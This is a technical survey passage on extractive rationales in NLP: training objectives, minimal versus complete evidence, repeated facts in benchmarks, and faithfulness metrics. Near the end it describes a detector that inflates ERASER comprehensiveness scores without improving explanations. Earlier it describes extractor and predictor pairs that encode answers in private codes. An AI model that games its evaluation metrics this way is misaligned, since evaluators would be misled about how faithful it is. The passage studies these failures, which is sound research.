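The 2024 paper instead drops the mutual information criterion and looks only at the complement. Liu and colleagues choose the rationale whose removal changes the prediction most:

maximize KL( *P*(*Y*|*X*) ‖ *P*(*Y*|*X*₋*Z*) )

Here *X* is the full text, *X*₋*Z* is the complement, and KL measures the difference between the two sets of label probabilities. They call this maximizing the remaining discrepancy. It is close to ERASER's comprehensiveness score, but they use it to train the extractor rather than to evaluate it.

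The argument for it is that the comments on taste are related to the appearance label only because they hint at what the beer looks like. A reader who has seen the comments on appearance learns nothing more about the label from the comments on taste, so removing the latter leaves the label's probabilities unchanged, just as removing irrelevant text does. In the example above, a review that praises both appearance and taste has a 90% chance of a positive label. Removing the comments on taste leaves that chance at 90%, so the KL divergence is zero. Removing the comments on appearance lowers it to 75.6%, and the KL divergence is about 0.07 (using natural logarithms).

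The extractor therefore gains nothing by moving from irrelevant text to spurious text. A penalty added to the old criterion can remove the gain only if its weight is exactly right. If the weight is too small, spurious text still scores better than irrelevant text, and if it is too large, the penalty dominates and irrelevant text can score about as well as the real evidence.

The argument is about the true probabilities, which Liu and colleagues have to estimate with a trained predictor. If that predictor has learned to rely on the comments on taste, removing them will change its output. Repeated evidence is also a problem, as it is for any deletion test. Each complaint in our film review can look irrelevant until the extractor removes both.

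The method also gives up the main advantage of select-then-predict models, which is the guarantee that predictions depend only on the rationale. During training, the predictor reads the full text and the complement but never the rationale alone. Liu and colleagues describe their aim as explaining how the text relates to the label, not explaining a particular model's output, so the method looks for support in the first section's sense.

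The table gives F1 against human markings, with about 10% of each review selected.

| Dataset | 2016 design | Best earlier method | Remaining discrepancy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beer: appearance | 60.0 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Beer: smell | 43.5 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Beer: palate | 52.4 | 53.1 | 63.5 |
| Hotel: location | 51.4 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Hotel: service | 43.1 | 44.7 | 46.3 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 35.6 | 37.6 | 36.6 |

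Liu and colleagues also tried selecting 20% and 30%. Their method had the highest score in 17 of the 18 comparisons, but its lead exceeded four points in only two. They report a score of only 36.2 on beer appearance for Chang and colleagues' method, well below the 2016 design's score, but they took that figure from another paper instead of running the method themselves.

### Correlations that the extractor creates

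Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that an extractor can create a spurious correlation even when the data contains none. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, all containing full stops, so the presence of a full stop gives no information about the label. An untrained extractor, whose choices are more or less arbitrary, might happen to select the full stop in 300 positive reviews and 200 negative ones. The predictor receives only these selections, and 60% of the full stops in them come from positive reviews, so it starts to treat a full stop as a weak sign of a positive review. This rewards the extractor for selecting full stops from positive reviews more often, which strengthens the correlation.

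In the original data, a full stop *T* satisfies *P*(*Y*|*T*) = *P*(*Y*). Among the examples that a particular extractor *g* passes on, the relevant probability is *P*(*Y*|*T*, *g*), which need not equal *P*(*Y*). Earlier work treated *P*(*Y*|*T*) and *P*(*Y*|*T*, *g*) as the same. Liu and colleagues consider degeneration one result of this mistake. Their account explains how a private code could begin even if the extractor doesn't yet know the label.

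To show the effect, they trained an extractor only to keep about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for correct predictions. A predictor trained on these essentially random selections got about 95% of the labels right on its training data. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% right on the same selections, so they contained little real evidence. The first predictor also did much worse on new reviews. However, this result doesn't prove that the extractor introduced a bias, because a neural network can memorise training examples from random fragments without one.

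They then test this more directly by training a second extractor, the attacker, to select text that makes the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can select one from a negative review and flip the prediction. But if the predictor responds only to real praise, no text in a wholly negative review will flip it. The attacker succeeded very often against the 2016 design.

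To correct the predictor, they train it to output 50% for each label on the attacker's selections, while it continues to learn the correct labels from the ordinary extractor's selections. The attacker and the rest of the system take turns training. Afterwards, the attacker succeeded only about half the time, as expected from random guessing.

One might worry about mixed reviews. Our negative film review contains the sentence "The lighting is lovely", which the attacker could select, and the correction would then teach the predictor to treat real praise as neutral. Liu and colleagues reply that praise is more common in positive reviews. Write *P*₁ for the share of positive reviews that contain a certain kind of praise and *P*₂ for the share of negative ones. If both extractors select it whenever it occurs, training moves the predicted probability of "positive" towards

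(*P*₁ + 0.5*P*₂) / (*P*₁ + *P*₂)

which is at least 0.75 whenever *P*₁ is at least as large as *P*₂. The predictor still gives the right label, but with less confidence. Mixed reviews also make the attack harder to interpret, since some successful attacks may have used real praise or criticism instead of a meaningless pattern.

The correction improved the F1 of the 2016 design in all nine beer comparisons, with the largest gain from 48.8 to 57.8. But each text result comes from a single random seed, and in another paper by the same group, the 2016 design's F1 for beer smell had a standard deviation of 10.4 points over five seeds. The consistent gains are encouraging, but the size of each is uncertain.

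Liu and colleagues also compared their method with Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, which they either gave two worked examples in the prompt or fine-tuned (trained further) on the labels. The table gives F1 scores. The corrected 2016 design selected about 10% of the text.

| Dataset | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | Corrected 2016 design |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beer: appearance | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.8 |
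| Beer: smell | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.6 |
| Beer: palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.0 |
| Hotel: location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 51.7 |
| Hotel: service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.1 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 36.4 |

The small specialised model is competitive with Llama, but the comparison is rough. Liu and colleagues didn't limit the length of Llama's selections, and Llama sometimes wrote commentary instead of just an extract, so they used another language model to recover the quoted words. Llama 3.1 8B was also small even when it was released in 2024, so these results provide little evidence about what current language models can do.

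### Stopping once the label is clear

An extractor can also select some real evidence but miss the rest, because a second piece barely improves the prediction, as with the two complaints in our film review. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, measured this on beer reviews by replacing some of the human-marked words with random words from the same review. The predictor's accuracy rose with the share of marked words, but more slowly once the share passed about 60%. Training on prediction alone therefore does little to make the extractor replace the remaining noise with evidence.

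They instead train the extractor to maximize the norm, or length, of the vector that the predictor computes from the rationale before choosing a label. The predictor still learns from the labels. The idea comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, which found that networks tend to produce long vectors for the kinds of input they have learned to use and short ones for other inputs. In the beer test, accuracy rose more slowly as the share of marked words increased, but the norm rose faster.

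These are the F1 scores with about 15% of the text selected. The second column is for the attack-based correction.

| Dataset | 2016 design | With attacker | Norm only | Norm and prediction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beer: appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer: smell | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel: service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

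A long vector shows that the network responds to the text, but the text may still not support the label. A predictor that had learned a code based on commas might well produce a long vector for a comma. The best results come from combining the norm with the old criterion, prediction. Liu and colleagues explain that while most of the selection is still wrong, prediction gives a strong training signal and the norm gives a weak one. Prediction helps the extractor find the first piece of evidence, and the norm then trains it to find the rest.

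## Minimal rationales against complete ones

An extractor that stops at the first convincing piece of evidence has enough to justify the output, but it may have missed half of the support. Suppose a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 on the whole film review. It gives 0.90 on sentence 2 alone ("The plot makes no sense"), 0.90 on sentence 4 alone ("I wanted to leave after an hour"), and 0.94 on the two together. The probability is 0.93 if either sentence is removed from the review, and 0.30 if both are removed.

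| Rationale | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness score (higher is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentence 2 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 |
| Sentence 4 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 |
| Sentences 2 and 4 | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 | 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 |

Sentences 2 and 4 are each a minimal rationale, and only the two together are complete. Deleting either complaint alone lowers the probability by 0.02, because the other still supports the prediction, while deleting both lowers it by 0.65. A researcher who deletes only one sentence at a time may therefore mistakenly conclude that neither matters.

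### Searching for every minimal rationale

One response is to keep looking after finding the first minimal rationale. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) gives a procedure for this that works on any trained model. Here *f*(*x*ₛ) is the model's probability when it is given only the words in a set *S*, with an average value in place of every other word, and *τ* is the probability at which the decision counts as made. The set *S* is a minimal rationale if *f*(*x*ₛ) ≥ *τ* and no smaller set inside it reaches *τ*.

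The procedure removes words one at a time, always choosing the word whose removal lowers the probability least, until none are left. It then puts words back in reverse order until the probability reaches *τ*. The restored words are the first minimal rationale. The procedure deletes them from the text and repeats the process until the remaining text no longer reaches *τ*. With whole sentences as units and *τ* = 0.85, it would return sentences 2 and 4 of the film review as separate rationales, then stop because the rest scores only 0.30. In one beer review with a positive prediction for smell, it found three separate minimal rationales.

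Carter and colleagues call the resulting collection complete because the decision no longer holds without it, but the collection can still miss some of the support. If the remaining text had scored 0.80, the search would have stopped and left out a good deal of evidence. The sets also can't share words. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a review in which "Tastes good" and "Tastes refreshing" are each enough. Once the search has put "Tastes" in the first set, it can't find the second.

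Some minimal rationales are also artefacts of deleting text. *Learning What Matters* (2026) describes this in language models that have to follow a chain of records to an answer. When the researchers hid all but a fragment of the chain, the model often copied the only value still visible, so the fragment could preserve the answer without containing the evidence needed to work it out. Which rationales are minimal depends on the model. When Carter and colleagues trained two different networks on the same beer reviews, the minimal rationales from one were usually not enough for the other.

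### Three conditions at once

In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues instead ask for a single rationale that is both sufficient and complete. Write *X* for the text, *R* for the rationale, *R*ᶜ for the complement and *Y* for the label, and let *z*ᵢ be 1 if word *i* is in the rationale and 0 if not. The conditions are

sufficiency: *p*(*Y*|*R*) = *p*(*Y*|*X*)

comprehensiveness: *H*(*Y*|*R*ᶜ) ≥ *H*(*Y*|*R*) + *h*

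compactness: Σᵢ *z*ᵢ ≤ *s* and Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ₋₁| ≤ *c*

The rationale must predict the label as well as the full text does. The unselected text must leave at least *h* more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does. The rationale can contain at most *s* words, with at most *c* switches between selected and unselected text.

The uncertainties are averages over a dataset, but the film review illustrates the second condition. If the rationale is sentence 2, it gives a probability of 0.90, or 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the complement gives 0.93, or 0.37 bits. The condition fails because the complement is less uncertain than the rationale. If the rationale contains both complaints, it leaves 0.33 bits and the complement leaves 0.88, so the condition holds for any *h* up to 0.55.

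Yu and colleagues prove that a selection meeting all three conditions minimizes their training loss, but they don't prove that such a selection exists. If a review contains 40 words of evidence and the length limit *s* is 20, at least 20 words of evidence have to stay in the complement.

The complement predictor from the previous section, used there to stop private codes, also enforces the second condition by discouraging omissions. As long as sentence 4 stays in the complement, this predictor can get the label right, so training pushes the extractor to select sentence 4 as well. The length penalty also helps because, unlike the one in the 2016 design, it is zero until the selection exceeds *s* words.

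The test used whole beer reviews with labels for appearance. People had marked about 18% of the words, and each design selected about 20%.

| Design | Correct labels (%) | Share of human-marked words selected (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2016 design | 83.9 | 80.0 |
| 2016 design with complement predictor | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| Introspective extractor | 87.5 | 59.6 |
| Introspective extractor with complement predictor | 86.9 | 79.4 |

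The complement predictor makes the rationales from both designs more complete. But the full system, in the last row, finds no more of the marked text than the plain 2016 design, though it predicts labels better.

The team also showed people only the unselected words from passages about appearance and asked them to guess the label. If the rationales had contained all the evidence, people would have been right about half the time. They were right 63.5% of the time with the words the 2016 design had not selected and 58.0% of the time with those the full system had not selected, so even the full system missed some evidence.

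A complement predictor can also make a rationale too long. In another test, the task was to identify the relation between two nouns in a sentence. For a sentence containing "software company", Yu and colleagues consider those two nouns enough, but the full system also selected "working for a" and, from later in the sentence, "loans". They suspect that such words merely correlate with the label in the data. An extractor trained to leave no predictive words out of the rationale has to select them too.

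Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, had independently developed a similar method a year earlier to find personal attacks in online comments. A comment with no visible attack is probably harmless, so they set the prediction for a blank comment to 0.05 and trained the extractor to bring the prediction from the complement close to that value. Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee (2021), in *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization*, instead train a model to be as uncertain as possible on the complement. For two labels, this means predicting 50% each, which would be odd for comments with no visible attack.

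They also found that if the extractor removes words only from abusive comments, the complement predictor can recognize abuse just from the presence of gaps. To prevent this, they trained the predictor with half the comments given the pattern of gaps from another comment, pairing abusive comments with harmless ones.

### When each kind is wanted

Complete rationales are useful in content moderation. Carton and colleagues point out that a moderator who sees only one of the five insults in a comment gets a partial picture of it. If the platform shows the same rationale to the commenter, it may imply that the other four insults were acceptable.

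Completeness also matters when someone has to act on every relevant passage. If a clerk removes a patient's diagnosis from a file before releasing it, a single missed mention still discloses the diagnosis. An auditor checking a figure wants to see every place it appears, because the values may differ. When passages conflict, as with AVeriTeC's claim about greenhouse emissions, a reader who stops at the first set that seems sufficient may reach the wrong verdict.

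The case for minimal rationales is strongest when a reader only needs to check a claim. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification*, argue that one minimal group of evidence is enough for this in practice. They add that people are good at finding one such group but struggle to list them all, and that different annotators choose different groups. An extractor that aims for completeness therefore has a target that people can't reliably define. Repeated evidence also makes the reasoning harder to follow.

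One way to find a minimal group of sentences is to have a language model judge single sentences, then pairs, then larger combinations, stopping at the first size that fully supports the claim. On claims from WiCE, a dataset based on Wikipedia, 64.0% of the groups found this way exactly matched one chosen by people, compared with 45.6% when the same model was simply asked for a minimal group. The model then reconstructed each claim from its evidence. Using all the human groups combined, instead of only the smallest, nearly doubled the average length of the evidence from 37 to 72 words but raised the reconstructions' word-overlap score only from 0.294 to 0.302.

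But a repeated fact can't add much to a reconstruction, so this test favours short evidence. Like FEVER's score, the search assumes that a sufficient group of sentences stays sufficient when more are added. Li and colleagues also left contradictions out of their study, so their argument doesn't cover the cases where completeness matters most.

Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, propose a compromise. Their system ranks every candidate sentence, aiming to put a smallest sufficient set first, and the reader stops whenever she has seen enough. The score for one claim is

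1 / (*r* − *r** + 1)

where *r* is the number of sentences she must read in the system's order and *r** is the fewest that could settle the claim. If two sentences would do but she needs to read three, the score is 0.5.

OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.69 when it ranked all the sentences at once, and 0.75 when it chose them one at a time while considering those already chosen, which makes it easier to avoid repetition. Even so, it scored 0.94 on claims that one sentence could settle and only 0.51 on those that needed three or more.

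In a small study, five computer science students checked 100 claims with either this ranking or a fixed selection made by a language model. With the ranking, they reached the right verdict 94% of the time after reading 2.48 sentences on average, compared with 74% and 3.85 sentences for the fixed selection. Most of the difference came from claims they couldn't decide, which made up 5% with the ranking and 23% with the fixed selection. The fixed selections were longer than necessary and still often lacked essential evidence. The result supports putting the best evidence first and keeping the rest available more than it supports keeping evidence short.

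### Fitting the length to the text

Many methods avoid the choice between minimal and complete by selecting a fixed share of every text, such as 20%. That will be too much for some texts and too little for others. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) chooses the length separately for each text. It ranks the words with an existing method such as attention, deletes the top word, then the top two, and so on up to a limit, and records how much the model's prediction changes each time. It then selects the length that changed the prediction most.

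Suppose the ranking for the film review is 2, 4, 1, 3, with sentences as units. Deleting sentence 2 lowers the probability by 0.02, and deleting sentence 4 as well brings the drop to 0.65. Also deleting sentence 1, which praises the lighting, might raise the probability to 0.35, reducing the drop to 0.60. The method therefore selects sentences 2 and 4, which form the complete rationale. With a limit of one sentence, it would select sentence 2 and miss sentence 4.

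The table compares fixed and fitted lengths for the best ranking method on each dataset. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better for both, unlike in ERASER.

| Dataset | Average share selected (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SST | 20 → 16 | 0.54 → 0.52 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| AGNews | 20 → 16 | 0.28 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.30 |
| MultiRC | 20 → 15 | 0.42 → 0.46 | 0.12 → 0.11 |
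| Evidence Inference | 10 → 7 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.43 → 0.37 |

The fitted rationales are a fifth to a third shorter and about as comprehensive, but somewhat less sufficient. Chrysostomou and Aletras got larger gains when they used the same deletion test to choose the ranking method for each text and to choose between separate words and an unbroken span. This raised comprehensiveness on MultiRC to 0.69. But some of that gain is to be expected, because comprehensiveness is itself a deletion test.

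Brinner and Zarrieß do without a ranking. In their method, MaRC, an optimization procedure adjusts a number *λ* between 0 and 1 for each word while the trained classifier stays unchanged. At 1 the classifier receives the word as it is, and at 0 it receives a meaningless filler. The complement uses 1 − *λ* instead. For a label *c*, the procedure minimizes

−log *p*(*c* | kept text) + log *p*(*c* | complement) + length penalty + smoothness penalty

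With natural logarithms, the first two terms add up to 0.03 if the procedure keeps only sentence 2 of the film review, and to −1.14 if it keeps both complaints. Without the complement term, the values would be 0.11 and 0.06, a difference so small that the length penalty could easily outweigh it. The complement term therefore makes the second complaint worth selecting.

The smoothness penalty favours phrases over scattered words. Each word has a weight that also influences its neighbours, by an amount that falls off along a bell curve:

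influence of word *i* on word *j* = *w*ᵢ · exp(−(*i* − *j*)² / *σ*ᵢ)

The procedure sums these influences to get *λ* for each word. It adjusts both *w* and *σ*, and the penalty favors wide curves but still allows sharp edges where they help.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews with ERASER's fuller markings, which by their count cover 31.4% of the words. They averaged the comprehensiveness score over 19 cut-offs, from 5% to 95% of the words.

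| Method | Token F1 | Span F1 | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.518 |
| MaRC without the complement term | 0.396 | 0.123 | 0.304 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.496 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | 0.728 |

MaRC agrees best with the human markings, and removing the complement term worsens every score. Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random order and averages the change that each one causes, finds text whose deletion does far more damage to the model's prediction, but that text looks less like what people mark. MaRC is slow, and one explanation can take two to three minutes. It also doesn't fully determine how long a rationale should be. The values of *λ* are continuous, so Brinner and Zarrieß trained a separate regression model to decide what share of the words to display.

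### The same fact in several places

Long documents repeat facts, and annotators often mark only one of the places where a fact appears. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) measured the consequences. One of its examples is a question about the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer is 92%, and the marked evidence is a chart on page 7. The number also appears in the text of page 7, and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

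Two datasets of questions about documents with text, tables and charts contain unmarked copies of the evidence. In MMLongBench-Doc, which uses long PDF files, 19.5% of 154 questions had an unmarked copy that stated the same value for the same thing. In MMDocRAG, where a system chooses from a list of candidate passages and images, an unmarked candidate was enough to establish a required fact in 28.1% of 196 questions. Copies were most common in financial reports, where about half the questions had one.

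The language model Claude made these annotations, and two people independently rechecked 60 of the questions. They confirmed nearly all the copies, but in each set they also found copies in 2 of the 15 questions that Claude had labelled copy-free. Correcting for these missed copies would raise both rates to roughly a third, though 15 questions per set is a small sample. FEVER's annotators likewise missed or skipped more than a quarter of the sentences that experts selected.

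Copies distort citation scores in two ways. A system that cites an unmarked copy is penalised for a wrong citation. When the marked passages repeat each other, as they did in 46% of the MMDocRAG questions, a system that cites only one of them loses credit for missing the others. Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 systems, accepting valid copies and no longer requiring a passage whose facts the system had already covered. Among the 65 stronger systems, 11.4% of pairwise orderings reversed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cited 4.7 passages per question, fell from 9th to 19th. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for this task rose from 20th to 4th, and models with that training cited about two passages per question. The ranking therefore depends partly on whether the score favours complete evidence, as the old one did, or accepts minimal evidence, as the new one does.

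The effect on removal tests is larger. Yuan and colleagues gave four models six pages that included both the marked evidence and a copy, and kept the questions each model answered correctly. They then hid either only the marked evidence or every known occurrence of the fact.

| Model | Questions | Still correct with marked places hidden (%) | Still correct with all known places hidden (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
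| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2 | 31.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0 | 20.0 |

Depending on the model, 41% to 56% of the correct answers survived the first test but not the second. Hiding only the marked evidence would suggest that these answers didn't depend on it, when they depended on information that the document repeated. The samples are small, and InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 failed a check of whether hiding a fact with no known copy removes it, mostly because the fact was still visible somewhere. This failure would make the reported effect too small. *Cited but Unused* (2026) adds that a model may produce the right value from memory, which has the same effect as another copy.

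Building test data by removal can exclude the difficult cases. *DocAttriBench* (2026) reports that hiding its marked evidence made the correct answer less likely in 88.9% of cases for one model. It selected this evidence by hiding each part of a page and keeping the part whose removal mattered most, then filtered out ambiguous questions. Yuan and colleagues compared *DocAttriBench* with the questions they had annotated and found that it had kept 68% of those without a copy but only 37% of those with one. The 88.9% may therefore partly reflect which questions remained.

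Their remedy is to find the copies first and hide them all. A model that can read images writes down the fact in the marked region, along with its key figures or phrases. A search then collects other regions that might contain the fact, the same model checks each one, and the test hides every region the model confirms. For the three smaller models, this reduced the share of answers that survived from 76–86% to 32–38%. Hiding the annotated copies instead reduced it to 20–24%, so the automatic method achieved 78% of that reduction.

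Hiding every block of text that contains a key figure or phrase reduced survival even further, to 8–21%, but it covered three times the area. Only 27% of the extra blocks were real copies, compared with 61% for the checked version, because a number such as "41%" can have several unrelated meanings in the same report. However, when the checked version searched whole documents, it found only about half the pages with copies, below the team's 70% target.

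Even a perfect version of this test would show only that the answer depends on the fact. If pages 7 and 34 both give the figure of 92%, the model can still answer correctly with one page hidden but not with both hidden, whichever page it originally used.

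## Whether the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores measure faithfulness

Human rationales can be used to check the scores themselves. If people have marked the text that determines a label, an accurate model should reach that label from the marked text alone and should do worse without it. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied both scores to human rationales from six datasets: the film reviews, SST, MultiRC, FEVER, e-SNLI and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks.

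The human rationales often scored badly. RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, was generally the most accurate of the four models tested. But on five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, which are older, simpler models. Some variation is legitimate, because faithfulness is relative to a model, and different models can rely on different text. A bad score could also mean that the annotators left something out, or that the score is misleading.

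Carton and colleagues reverse ERASER's sufficiency score so that higher is better:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r*))

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of the predicted label given the full text, and *p*(*r*) is its probability given the rationale. A rationale that fully preserves the prediction scores 1.

In one FEVER example, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator's selection left out the album's title and had a sufficiency score of 0.005. That low score is fair, because the selection doesn't show which album the release date belongs to.

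In another example, the score is misleading. Annotators highlighting personal attacks marked nothing in the Wikipedia comment "makes sense . have a good one ." The empty rationale still got a sufficiency of 0.971, because the model predicts "no attack" even on blank input. Its comprehensiveness was 0, because removing an empty rationale leaves the input unchanged.

### Correcting for blank input

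Carton and colleagues therefore compare each score with the model's output on blank input, written *p*(∅). If the full text gives the highest probability, their formulas simplify to

corrected sufficiency = (*p*(*r*) − *p*(∅)) / (*p*(*x*) − *p*(∅))

corrected comprehensiveness = (*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x*∖*r*)) / (*p*(*x*) − *p*(∅))

with results outside the range from 0 to 1 moved to the nearer end. Suppose two models each give "negative" a probability of 0.95 on a film review and 0.90 on the rationale. Their uncorrected sufficiency is the same. But on blank input the first model gives 0.45 and the second gives 0.85. The corrected scores are 0.45/0.50 = 0.90 and 0.05/0.10 = 0.50, because the second model was already close to its answer without any text. For the harmless comment, the rationale and the blank input are identical, so the corrected sufficiency is 0.

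On FEVER, deleting the evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones. The correction evened this out, which suggests the difference came from the model's bias towards one label. The correction also mostly removed the apparent advantage of the weaker models, except for logistic regression on SST. That model's probabilities often lay between 0.5 and 0.7, which made the denominator so small that modest changes produced very high scores.

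The scores are still unstable after the correction. During RoBERTa's training, both scores kept changing after its accuracy had leveled off, so the same rationale can score differently on two equally accurate versions of a model.

### Finding irrelevant and redundant words

A rationale that contains the whole text would get excellent scores, however much of it was irrelevant. To detect such padding, Carton and colleagues remove a random share of the rationale's words, from none to all in steps of 5%, and plot how both corrected scores fall. The shapes of the two curves suggest what the rationale contains:

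| Rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, with little to spare | Falls fast | Falls fast |
| Redundant | Falls slowly | Falls fast |
| Padded with irrelevant words | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |
| Made of parts that only work together | Falls fast | Falls slowly |

If the rationale for our film review contains both complaints, removing one leaves it sufficient. But the removed complaint moves to the complement, where it supports the prediction by itself, so comprehensiveness drops quickly. The opposite happens with the Rodney King claim from FEVER, which needs two sentences. Removing one of them makes the rationale insufficient, but that sentence can't settle the claim alone, so comprehensiveness stays high.

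The curves showed redundancy in the film reviews, SST and the Wikipedia comments, and dependence between parts in e-SNLI and MultiRC. On FEVER, both scores fell quickly. According to the table, this indicates brevity, but in their discussion Carton and colleagues attribute it to irrelevance.

### Text with holes in it

All of these scores depend on how a model handles text with pieces missing, but models usually train on whole documents. A fall in probability may mean that the removed text supported the prediction, or only that the remaining fragments are unlike anything in the training data.

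Carton and colleagues found some support for the second explanation. On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa predicted labels from rationales more accurately when it had trained on rationales instead of full texts. The improvement was clearest on e-SNLI. But rationales in that dataset are much longer for some labels than for others, so the retrained model may have learned to use their length as a clue.

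Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, put the objection differently. They accept that, for a given trained model, removing words caused the output to change, but they question why the model gives that particular output. On ordinary text, the output mostly reflects what the model learned from its training data, but on text unlike any in that data, it can depend heavily on chance, such as the random numbers from which training started.

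Their example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with BERT's mask token, a special symbol for a hidden word. Every score then depends on the model's prediction for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data for this task. A reader would expect the score to reflect what the model had learned about words.

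The method of removal also matters. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and compared how much accuracy fell. Using the mask token or blocking the model's attention to the removed words reduced accuracy the least. On SST, replacing words with vectors of zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token. Deleting words, as ERASER does, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention. Since the missing words were the same, these differences can't be due to lost evidence.

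To fix this, they also train the model on incomplete text. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy on normal text by only 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on text with words removed by up to 22.9 points.

Training on incomplete text also changed the scores a great deal. Hase and colleagues tested random search, which tries many random selections and keeps the one with the best score. On BoolQ, its comprehensiveness was 0.56 for an ordinary BERT and 0.32 for one trained on incomplete text. They explain that unfamiliar input makes it easier to find a selection that drives the probability to 0 or 1. This is probably part of the reason, but the retrained model has also been trained to classify incomplete text, so it may be better at using whatever evidence remains.

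Random search had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons when each method used a typical 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. The only method that consistently beat random search was a more systematic search, which starts from ten random selections and keeps changes that improve the score. Hase and colleagues recommend this search for models trained on incomplete text, for which they consider it safe to optimize the scores directly.

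They acknowledge that their training isn't guaranteed to remove the influence of the random starting point. The training also produces a new model, so the scores no longer describe the original. Someone using a commercial model through its public interface usually can't retrain it this way.

### A separate model as judge

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, instead train a second model, EVAL-X, to evaluate rationales and detect the private codes that an extractor and predictor can develop when they train together. EVAL-X trains on inputs in which a coin toss determines whether each part is hidden. The coin tosses are independent of the label, so EVAL-X can't learn a code from the pattern of hidden parts. To score an extractor, the researcher gives EVAL-X only the selected parts and counts how often it predicts the correct label.

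In a test on images of handwritten digits, one extractor selected a single pixel from each image. Its own predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from that pixel, but EVAL-X identified 11.4%, about as many as by guessing. The extractor had classified the digit and encoded its answer in the pixel's position.

EVAL-X helps detect such codes, but it measures whether the selected text predicts the label. Hase and colleagues object that a score from a separate model may not reflect what the original model relied on.

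### Raising the scores on purpose

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far the ERASER scores can rise without any improvement in the rationales. The title refers to the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it. Their method adds a detector to an existing model and works as follows:

1. Take every training text and make two more versions of it, one with only the rationale and one with the rationale deleted.
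2. Train the detector to distinguish the three versions and, for the two incomplete ones, to identify the label that the rationale was for.
3. If the detector recognizes a normal text, return the original model's prediction.
4. If it recognizes a rationale for some label, return a probability of 1 for that label.
5. If it recognizes a text with the rationale deleted, return a probability of 0 for that label.

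Suppose the original model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7 on a review and 0.4 after the rationale is removed. The rationale's comprehensiveness score is 0.3. With the detector, the second probability becomes 0 and the score rises to 0.7, the highest possible for that review. The prediction and rationale for the unaltered review stay the same.

The table shows results on film reviews, with 10% of the tokens as the rationale. Hsia and colleagues also reverse the sign of the sufficiency score, so the figures here follow ERASER's convention, where lower is better. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

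| Method for choosing tokens | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

The label F1 stayed at 92.4 throughout. Comprehensiveness rose by 0.59 on average, while sufficiency improved by only 0.05, partly because the original model was already confident when it saw only the rationale. On BoolQ, the average improvements were 0.63 and 0.20. With the detector, even random tokens scored higher for comprehensiveness than any other method did without it.

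An honest developer would not add such a detector, and adding one changes the model somewhat. But the two systems give the same predictions and rationales for normal reviews, and their comprehensiveness scores are 0.18 and 0.89. The score therefore depends on how a system treats incomplete text, which may be weak evidence of how it treats a normal review.

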